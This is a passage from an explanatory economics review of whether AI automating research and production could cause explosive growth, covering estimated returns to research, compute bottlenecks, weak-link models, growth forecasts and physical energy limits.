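| Chip production | With robots, builds and runs more chip plants | Years to build a plant | 80% | 90% |

They expect AI to take over software work first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip engineering would follow later because engineers rely more on knowledge passed from master to apprentice and have to test their ideas on physical equipment. Chip production would come last because it needs capable robots.

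The odds are judgements that leave out regulation and war, but some evidence supports them. Doubling the resources for hardware research has led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar could buy. Those resources included equipment as well as people, so extra thinking alone would achieve less. The argument for chip production relies more on arithmetic. Self-reproducing machines would grow at a steady rate even without design improvements, so any lasting improvement would make growth accelerate, unless raw materials became harder to extract at the same time.

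The slower loops matter because they could still produce an explosion if the software loop is too weak. But the software loop is the one a single company could run by itself, on chips it already has.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's central estimates, the work AI models do per unit of computing power grows about 2.5-fold each year, and the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubles 1.33 times a year and staff 1.24 times, so *r* is about 1.07.

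In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill make estimates from historical data on several areas of AI research. The table shows their estimates and others that Tadepalli collects, and how each would affect doubling times in the simple model above.

| Area | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
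| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate by Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. The estimates also share some weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. The number of chips also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from the chips. In that case, *r* would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's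 initial training, and including them could raise *r*.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how quickly AI progress would speed up after AI took over all the research. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for three areas, which gives an *r* of about 1.4, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes four and a half months. If nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after the takeover of research.

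The averages they use also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That seems too generous, since researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts, and in most models doubling their number at most doubles the pace. With that assumption and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years, which is a small change. But the calculation also extends the model a long way. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power alone could run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. Nobody knows whether formulas that economists tested on growth of a few percent a year still work at that scale.

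Tadepalli objects to the simple model for another reason. In that model, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do the work of the person who led the development of the original GPT models. In his alternative, research consists of many different tasks, and AI has to improve in two ways. It has to become able to do a larger share of them, or the tasks left to humans will slow the research as a whole. It also has to become more efficient, or the company will have to spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

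Each kind of improvement has its own returns, and both have to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, based on how quickly the length of the tasks AI can complete has been growing. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, because its estimated returns are only 1.07. When he draws 200,000 random combinations from the plausible range of each input, progress accelerates in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a probability, and it is better read as evidence that the data are too uncertain to show whether progress would accelerate. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and this input accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the others combined.

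### Can research continue without more chips?

AI researchers would need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a million AI researchers might produce ideas faster than the available computers could test them.

How much a shortage of experiments slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for the shortage. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

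Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from staff to chips. Their first estimate is 2.58, which means staff and chips replace each other easily. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so each experiment became more expensive. This lowers the estimate to roughly zero, which means that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. A software explosion is possible under the first estimate if *r* is high enough, but they consider it implausible under the second.

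So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments used nine times as much computing power as the final training runs. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity, but a change in the ratio over the years would. Outsiders who disagree this much about the ratio's level are unlikely to know how it changed.

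Better software also lets researchers run experiments with less computing power. An improvement that halves the computing power needed to train a model also halves the amount needed to test ideas on a model of that quality. This solves the problem if small experiments remain informative, but not if the company uses the freed computing power to train a more powerful model and then has to run its experiments at the new scale. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but they don't know how far this will work for the ideas that matter most.

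Even an elasticity below 1 might allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example in which the elasticity is 0.83 and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold, fitting a decade of progress into four months. But the maximum speed-up is very sensitive to the elasticity. If thinking and experiments have equal weight, the same formula gives a maximum of 32-fold at 0.83 and only twofold at 0.5.

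Acceleration could also stop if AI used up the improvements it was good at finding. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part becomes the limit.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

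AI already does much of the work of developing AI. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

It is harder to say how much this speeds up the research. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues from this that each researcher gets more than twice as much done. For example, if coding makes up half of research and the other half stays the same, a standard formula gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The argument depends on a line of AI-written code being worth as much as a line was before 2025,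 and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 of the main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It used AI models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced work estimated to take such an engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have chosen to build less.

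A randomised trial would normally give a better answer, but developers have become reluctant to take part fully. METR (2026) reports that participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If people withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate how useful AI is.

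Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much more each improvement in AI speeds up research, so even a reliable figure for today's speed-up wouldn't settle the question. If AI doubled the pace of research but further improvements added nothing, doubling times would shorten only once. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the added help from each improvement using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. They calculate that each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, and 15% to a fourfold gain. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough as of September 2026, but had been getting stronger.

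### Acceleration in the whole economy

AI could improve quickly at designing better algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but much more slowly at the work customers pay for. Explosive progress in software might then do little for economic growth or for the AI owner's income. Models of the whole economy cover the case where the gains do spread, so that a richer economy can pay for more machines and more research.

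For most of history, according to Tom Davidson's 2021 account of accelerating growth, better ideas let people produce more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years growth was roughly proportional to population size. The loop broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson argues that AI could restore it, because a richer economy could build more AI workers.

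If AI could replace people in nearly all work, including research, output would feed back into labour, capital and ideas together. Doubling the workers and machines would double output with existing methods, and the extra workers would discover better methods that raise it further. Since each doubling of inputs would more than double output, growth would speed up. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), a review of such forecasts, Davidson gave a probability of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100.

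Aghion and colleagues study how much automation a singularity would need. In a simplified version of their model, *a* is the weight of machines in producing goods, *b* is their weight in research, and *r* is again the returns to research. A 1% improvement in technology eventually leads people to build 1/(1 − *a*)% more machines, because a more productive economy can afford them. Those machines raise research effort by *b* times that amount, and the extra research improves technology by *r* times as much again. The loop strengthens itself if

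*r* × *b* / (1 − *a*) > 1

With *r* = 1 and *a* = 1/3, roughly the share of income that has traditionally gone to capital, the condition holds if machines have a weight of more than two thirds in research. If AI does all the research, an *r* of 0.5 is enough as long as machines have a weight of more than a half in production. As production approaches full automation, *a* approaches 1 and the condition holds for almost any positive *r*. A self-reproducing economy of the kind Binder describes would therefore need only weak returns to research for its growth to accelerate.

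These results assume that extra machines can always partly make up for a shortage of people. Aghion and colleagues find that if some human tasks are essential, explosive growth may not happen even when AI does most of the research. Ord's point about generation times applies here too, since factories take time to build.

Several weak loops can also add up to a strong one. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, acceleration depends on the combined strength of the software loop and the economic loops, in which AI raises income and the income pays for chips and data. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and two economic loops have strengths of 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although no single loop is strong enough to cause this alone. Loops can also combine this way inside a single company that spends its AI revenue on more chips, as AI companies already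 do.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which a singularity can occur without researchers. Producing something also generates data about how to produce it, and AI learns from the data. Returns to data diminish steeply. In one example, ten times as much data makes machines only 58% more productive at a task. If the number of machines is fixed, automation eventually becomes very slow. In the same example, each halving of the share of tasks left to humans then takes 16 times as long as the one before.

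If people can also save and build more machines, output instead becomes infinite in finite time, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. More machines produce more goods and therefore more data, which makes every machine more productive. The extra output lets people build still more machines, so the growth rate rises as output grows.

This requires that AI can learn every task from enough data, that the data never go out of date, and that all producers share them for free. If companies kept their data secret, the last assumption would fail and each could learn only from its own production.

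## Why very capable AI might still bring modest growth

In the models described so far, growth explodes once machines can do all, or nearly all, of the work. If a few necessary tasks stay slow, the same kind of model can produce modest growth, however good AI becomes at everything else. Economists call such tasks weak links. In 1986, for example, a leaking rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and better engines would not have saved it.

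### How a few slow tasks limit output

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) explains weak links in *AI and Our Economic Future* with a simple formula. He uses two tasks, but it works for any number *n*. Suppose all the tasks are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so extra work on one is a poor replacement for missing work on another. If *X*<sub>1</sub> is the amount of the first task, *X*<sub>2</sub> the amount of the second, and so on, output is their harmonic mean:

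*Y* = *n* / (1/*X*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*X*<sub>2</sub> + … + 1/*X*<sub>*n*</sub>)

If every amount starts at 1, *Y* is also 1. If AI then makes half the tasks free and unlimited, half of the fractions in the bracket fall to zero, so output doubles but rises no further. Making a share *s* of the tasks free multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). How much this adds to annual growth depends on how long the change takes.

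| Share of tasks made free | Output multiplied by | Added growth if it takes 30 years | Added growth if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.3% a year | 7% a year |
| 80% | 5 | 5.5% a year | 17% a year |
| 95% | 20 | 10.5% a year | 35% a year |
| 99% | 100 | 17% a year | 58% a year |

A sceptic and a believer can therefore both accept this formula but disagree about which tasks will remain and for how long. The sceptic might expect half of all tasks to become free over 30 years, while the believer expects 95% within ten. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two camps still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their views on AI.

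Jones gives an example from his own work. A desktop computer is now almost 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to choose the data, build the model and decide which hypotheses to test. The example shows how weak links have limited productivity so far, but it is a less reliable guide to the future because AI can increasingly do these cognitive tasks.

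### What the freed workers would do

The formula leaves every worker in the same task as before. Binder, who made the estimates of a self-reproducing economy, objects that workers would switch tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could help with the last one, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

Binder's figure of 20 matches the one in the table only by coincidence. He assumes that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of the remaining human work, whereas in the harmonic-mean formula, making 95% of tasks free multiplies output by 20 before any workers change tasks. If the freed workers then spread out over the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many people, and output rises 400-fold. With half of all tasks free, the same reallocation makes output rise fourfold instead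 of doubling.

This helps to explain why some models give very fast growth long before full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from Epoch AI, describes simulations in which growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year at between 50% and 70%. This surprised the researchers, but it is consistent with the harmonic-mean formula, in which output doubles if 30% of tasks no longer need workers and those workers move to the remaining tasks. An economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of earlier work, describes such a surge as short-term. Once AI has taken over the tasks it can do, growth has to come from another source.

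Binder's reply is strong if most people can learn the remaining tasks, but weaker if those tasks need rare skills, because former translators would not quickly become surgeons. He also expects that someone would have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold. That seems likely for tasks that are merely difficult, but it won't happen for tasks that customers or laws reserve for people.

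### What past automation suggests

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them changed the long-run rate. Jones thinks this is partly because ideas in any field become harder to find, so growth would have slowed without new technologies to take over from old ones. AI could be the next such technology. It might then change people's lives enormously and still only keep growth at 2% for a few more decades.

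Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines improve. Jones and Tonetti find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also calculate that if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain.

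In the model's projections, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the whole business sector's past pattern of automation. If AI makes the entire economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, which in practice means extremely fast growth in the years before. Even in this case, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

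Both results come from the same model, and we can't tell from the historical data which of the two patterns AI will follow. The data are also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in which years, a step they call "heroic".

Much of the research on weak links also comes from the same few people. Jones co-wrote both the paper by Aghion and colleagues and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. In June 2026, after finishing his article, he took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic. Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker support than if separate groups had written them.

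Jones expects something between a growth explosion and business as usual. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites his article as a reason to expect small effects at first. But Jones also thinks growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates almost all the weak links.

### Forecasts for the next few years

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7 points. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu and changed only the inputs.

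Binder says that the lower estimate, Acemoglu's, essentially assumes AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level for ten years. They have already improved well beyond that. Jones cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time. In June 2024 these were tasks that take a person about 11 minutes, and by mid-2026 they were tasks that take about 12 hours. Acemoglu's estimate is now best read as what the AI of 2023 could have added if it had never improved.

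Korinek and colleagues let AI improve in the three scenarios they wrote for the Anthropic Institute. Their model also consists of tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. AI takes over each task gradually, so some firms review contracts with AI while others still use people. AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management and office work. Workers who lose those jobs have to look for new ones, mostly elsewhere in the economy. The model's user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task, and how often it replaces workers rather than helping them.

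| Scenario | AI in 2030 | GDP growth by 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Gradual gains, similar to the internet's | 2.4% a year | 1.6% higher | Unemployment 0.1 points higher |
| Substantial | Adoption lags behind ability, and people still do most knowledge work | 5.4% a year | 8.3% higher | Employment in cognitive jobs down about 4% |
| Extreme | Better than people at most knowledge work, and does almost half of today's cognitive work | 15.4% a year | 32% higher | Unemployment nearly 12%, and almost one in five among cognitive workers |

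Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* compares the modest scenario to the internet. The extreme scenario probably requires self-improving AI that firms adopt extraordinarily fast, according to i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic*. Labour's share of income falls in every scenario. In the extreme scenario, it drops from 60% to 45%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

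Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults what they expect of AI and put the median answers into the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario. This is evidence about public opinion but hardly about the economy, since few respondents would know how fast firms will adopt AI.

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. In all three, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still needs physical work. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since their model omits some of the ways in which research and automation can speed each other up. The model also can't produce a singularity under any settings, or a slump in which people who lose their jobs stop spending and other firms then lay off workers, so its growth estimates could be too low or too high.

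### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" on AI's abilities, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they consider it extremely unlikely that growth will reach 10% a year in the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet money on a related claim. Their baseline is 4–5% a year, which is already a lot. At 4.7%, a country becomes twice as rich in 15 years. At 16.6%, it becomes ten times as rich in that time and a hundred times as rich in 30 years. They recommend deciding how rich a country will become before working out its growth rate, because a rate of 15% sounds much less extraordinary than the income it leads to.

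They agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth when machines replace labour. But they list five assumptions behind such results and argue that all five must hold.

However capable AI becomes, it won't affect the economy unless people use it, as Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Firms often take decades to adopt a technology. Electric motors raised factories' output only after owners had rearranged, and sometimes moved, plants built around a steam engine. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that the most productive firms have been pulling further ahead of their competitors, so good methods don't spread quickly even within an industry.

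Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an explosion without preventing it. He thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and points out that firms and households adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Moll and Imas reject the comparison with new workers. The comparison seems reasonable for work people already do remotely, but much less so for a hospital or factory that would have to rebuild around machines.

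Regulation could also slow adoption. Binder argues that a lasting ban is unlikely, because if one US state or country banned the robots, another would get the factories and the profits. But a delay of 15 years would be enough to make Moll and Imas right. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and Binder doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, so they disagree less than a reader would expect from their titles.

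**Continued high spending on what machines make.** When a product becomes cheap, people often spend less on it in total and more on things that are still expensive. This is called cost disease, or the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol.

Suppose half of all workers make gadgets and half care for the elderly, people spend half their money on each, and the elasticity of substitution is again 0.5. Machines then make gadget workers 100 times as productive. Gadgets become so cheap that people buy 18 times as many and still spend only 9% of their income on them. Most gadget makers become carers, and real income rises 3.3-fold. If gadget workers become another 100 times as productive, real income rises by only 19%, because gadgets are already a small part of spending.

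Something like this has happened before. According to Apricitas' *The Interpersonal Economy*, Americans' spending on goods fell from 40% of GDP in 1950 to 25% just before the Covid pandemic, while spending on services rose from 25% to 45%. Harford (2025) writes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that another doubling of farm productivity would barely register in GDP. Velikov's summary of Imas's essay *What Will Be Scarce?* cites research in which rising incomes contributed about three times as much to such shifts in spending as falling prices did, because richer people want different things.

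People may want some work to be done by humans. Machines can already pour coffee, but people still pay baristas. Coey (2025) argues that economists rely on cost disease too often, because a new technology can create a close substitute for something that seemed impossible to automate. A string quartet still needs four players, but a recording lets millions of people hear them. It is therefore very uncertain how much people will pay for a human once a machine offers something similar. Past spending on services is weak evidence, because for most services no such machine existed.

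**Fast growth needs buyers for the output and firms that invest to produce it.** The economist Diane Coyle writes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that most studies of AI look only at supply, and that few ask what the higher productivity will be for. Investment depends on saving as well as on expected sales. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* describes a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which the whole difference between the two growth rates comes from how saving responds to automation. Because one assumption about behaviour can change the result that much, there is good reason to distrust any single forecast.

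AI-driven cyberattacks could slow growth by destroying economic value. In a growth model, they would have the same effect as machines wearing out faster. To bring growth down from 15% to 5%, attacks would have to destroy roughly a tenth of the capital stock every year. That would be enormous damage, but the fear of attacks might also make firms slower to adopt AI.

The assumption that AI will automate research and so cause explosive technological progress seems less necessary than the others, since self-reproducing machines could multiply quickly even with fixed technology, as in the models of Binder and of Trammell and Korinek. Faster research matters more if automation is only partial, because it could remove the remaining weak links sooner.

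### Are the objections strong enough?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review nine objections to the idea that AI could bring growth of 30% a year. These include regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want, a preference for human-made goods, and physical limits. They find none of them decisive, and criticize many for not being quantified. For example, a critic who cites physical limits has to show that the economy would reach them before it had grown explosively, not just that they exist. They think regulation could seriously slow growth, but that this would probably require lasting cooperation around the world.

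Their own case includes a number that readers can check. If technology stays the same and an AI system that replaces one worker costs *c* dollars to build, growth exceeds 30% a year when

*c* ≤ $150,000 × *s*<sup>10/7</sup>

where *s* is the share of output that people save. Using Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, they put *c* at about $15,000, so saving 20% of output would be enough. At $150,000, people would have to save everything. Because Carlsmith's estimate is so uncertain, the calculation makes explosive growth plausible without showing that it is likely.

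Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Even odds are compatible with thinking that each objection to explosive growth is weak. If nine independent objections each had an 8% chance of being decisive, there would be a 53% chance that at least one was.

Samuel Hammond replied in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that machines alone can sustain endless growth only if doubling them at least doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than that, growth eventually stops. This is correct, but it can take a long time. Suppose that, in the earlier example where machines grow by 30% a year, output rises only with the 0.95th power of the number of machines. Their number still grows by 18% a year after it has risen a thousand-fold, and stops growing only after a trillion-fold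 increase. With a power of 0.8, it stops after about a thousand-fold increase. Hammond's point is a good argument against infinite growth, but a weak one against a few decades of very fast growth, unless returns diminish steeply.

Hammond also doubts that research can make up for diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research in the US economy as a whole. At that level, growth would accelerate if AI did all the research and machines had a weight of more than 0.68 in production. Hammond expects the returns to fall towards zero as the number of AI researchers grows. If the returns fell to 0.1, machines would need a weight of more than 0.9 for growth to accelerate. He predicts a possibly dramatic but temporary speed-up, and struggles to imagine growth staying at 30% a year.

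Historical evidence offers some support to both sides. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Their example shows that a society can build factories and reorganise work fast enough for double-digit growth. It doesn't show that the most advanced economies could do the same, because the poorer countries could copy technology and buy machines from abroad.

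### Production that barely shows up in GDP

Much of this disagreement is about GDP, whereas Binder estimates physical output. When statisticians calculate real GDP growth, they weight each product by how much people spend on it. In the gadget example, two 100-fold improvements raise the number of gadgets about 200-fold but real income less than fourfold, so GDP would rise much less than the gadget count.

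For this reason Binder thinks cost disease is real but beside the point. He writes that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters "is irrelevant to how fast this economy can grow", because factories don't need any of them. He thinks physical output better measures what is at stake, since military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built rather than on its price.

Physical output can grow very fast without much effect on GDP, but only while the automated sector gets a small share of spending. GDP includes investment, so new machines count towards it even if no consumer ever buys anything they make. If the automated sector received 13% of all spending and its output doubled every year, it would add about 13 percentage points to GDP growth. At 0.1% of spending, the same doubling would add a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. An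 industrial explosion could therefore be well under way before it appeared in the growth figures.

GDP can also miss gains to consumers. Korinek and colleagues note that it largely excludes what people do for themselves at home. If someone uses a free AI system to draft a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, that person is better off, but measured GDP may fall by $500. Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not fully reflect how much AI improves people's lives. An owner can't collect income from free benefits. But someone who controlled a fast-growing automated industry could have a great deal of physical power even while GDP grew by only 4% or 5% a year.

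## How large the gains can get, and how much risk they justify

The sunlight that reaches Earth sets a rough ceiling on production here. Binder puts current human power use at about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts). Sunlight delivers about 120,000 terawatts, according to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*. If each unit of output kept needing as much energy as it does now, output could double about 13 times before it used all that sunlight.

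A robot economy that doubled every year would reach the limit set by the sunlight that falls on Earth in thirteen years. The practical limit is lower, because nobody can capture all of that light. Covering all of Earth's land with Binder's short-lived panels would supply 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings away. At his maximum rate of one doubling every 16 days, that would take less than five months, though robots and chips might take much longer to multiply.

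People could also get more out of each unit of energy. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) calculate that productivity gains at their historical rate could support combined growth in population and income of about 1.2% a year. That is far too slow to sustain explosive growth. If output grew by 30% a year and energy efficiency by 1.2%, the economy would still need 28% more energy every year.

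### Waste heat and space

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that solar power redirects heat already arriving from the Sun, while nuclear and fossil fuels add new heat. Earth radiates heat into space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Extra heat equal to a tenth of incoming sunlight would therefore warm the surface by about 7°C, before any further effects such as melting ice. An economy that ran on nuclear power would reach that point after a little over nine doublings, or about 25 years of growth at 30% a year.

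In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) find that if energy use grows by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whatever the source of the energy. Solar power doesn't prevent this in the long run, because an economy that outgrew the sunlight reaching Earth would have to bring in more from space, which would also add heat. In Abbot and Malani's model, waste heat stops growth within a few hundred years under some plausible assumptions but never does under others, partly because people keep finding ways to use less energy.

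Moving industry into space would greatly raise the ceiling. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that capturing all the Sun's light would provide about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth could. That allows another 30 doublings. Cooling machines in space would be hard because a vacuum carries no heat away, so they can only radiate it. Zhu and Zhu think data centres in orbit would need radiating fins several square kilometres in area.

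Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits growth. After *t* years, even the fastest expansion has reached only the stars within *t* light years. If stars are spread evenly, the number reached rises with the cube of *t*, so it grows by 3/*t* a year. That is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. An economy could keep growing this way for a very long time, but it couldn't keep doubling at regular intervals.

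### How much better AI could get

Physics limits how efficiently conventional chips can compute, because erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat, called Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a chip at this limit could do about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per joule, roughly three million times more than today's figure of about 10<sup>13</sup>. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

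They add this to estimates for software and the number of chips. The common measure is effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power.

| What improves | Room for improvement | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10 trillion-fold | How efficiently human brains learn, and how much better than brains software could be |
| Chips, current technology | About 200-fold | An estimate by Epoch AI |
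| Chips, at Landauer's limit | 1 million-fold or more | Heat released by erasing bits |
| Number of chips, using sunlight on Earth | About 300,000-fold | 3,000 times more energy, and a 100 times larger share of it for AI |
| Number of chips, using the whole Sun | Another billion-fold | Solar power collected in space |

Better software alone could therefore raise effective compute by a factor of 10<sup>13</sup>. Adding better chips brings the total to about 10<sup>19</sup>, and adding more chips brings it to 10<sup>24</sup> on Earth or 10<sup>33</sup> with the whole Sun.

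The software estimate is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues assume that a person's brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations while learning over a lifetime, and that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10<sup>29</sup>. If each calculation is equally useful, software could become 100,000 times more efficient by matching the brain. They then multiply this by between 10,000 and a trillion, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. Their figure of 10 trillion is the midpoint, in orders of magnitude, of a range from a billion to 100 quadrillion. They describe the work as a rough research note.

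These numbers measure computing and aren't forecasts of wealth. If weak links hold back the rest of the economy, a trillion times more computing might make people only a few times richer.

The sceptical essay *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* argues that thermodynamics rules out explosive growth because real computers can never reach Landauer's limit. They probably can't, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because chips that never got within a factor of 1,000 of the limit could still become about 3,000 times more efficient than today's.

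### Does the ceiling change anyone's choice?

Output has a ceiling, but on Earth alone it is about 6,700 times today's level. Someone with $1 million who kept the same share of an economy that size would own the equivalent of $6.7 billion. Making the ceiling ten times higher or lower would hardly affect a company's decision on whether to build a data centre next year. Shortages of metals and oil would also constrain growth long before sunlight did.

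The limit on gains could matter more to someone deciding how much risk to accept. Infinite gains might seem to justify almost any risk, but whether they do depends on how much the person who gets them values extra wealth.

Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a number called risk aversion, or gamma. When a person's wealth doubles, the value of one more dollar to them falls to 1/2<sup>gamma</sup> of what it was. With a gamma of 1, the next dollar is worth half as much, and with a gamma of 2 it is worth a quarter as much. A person with a gamma of 1 would be indifferent to a coin flip that either doubled or halved their wealth. A person with a gamma of 2 would refuse any coin flip that could cost them more than half of their wealth, even if the prize were infinite.

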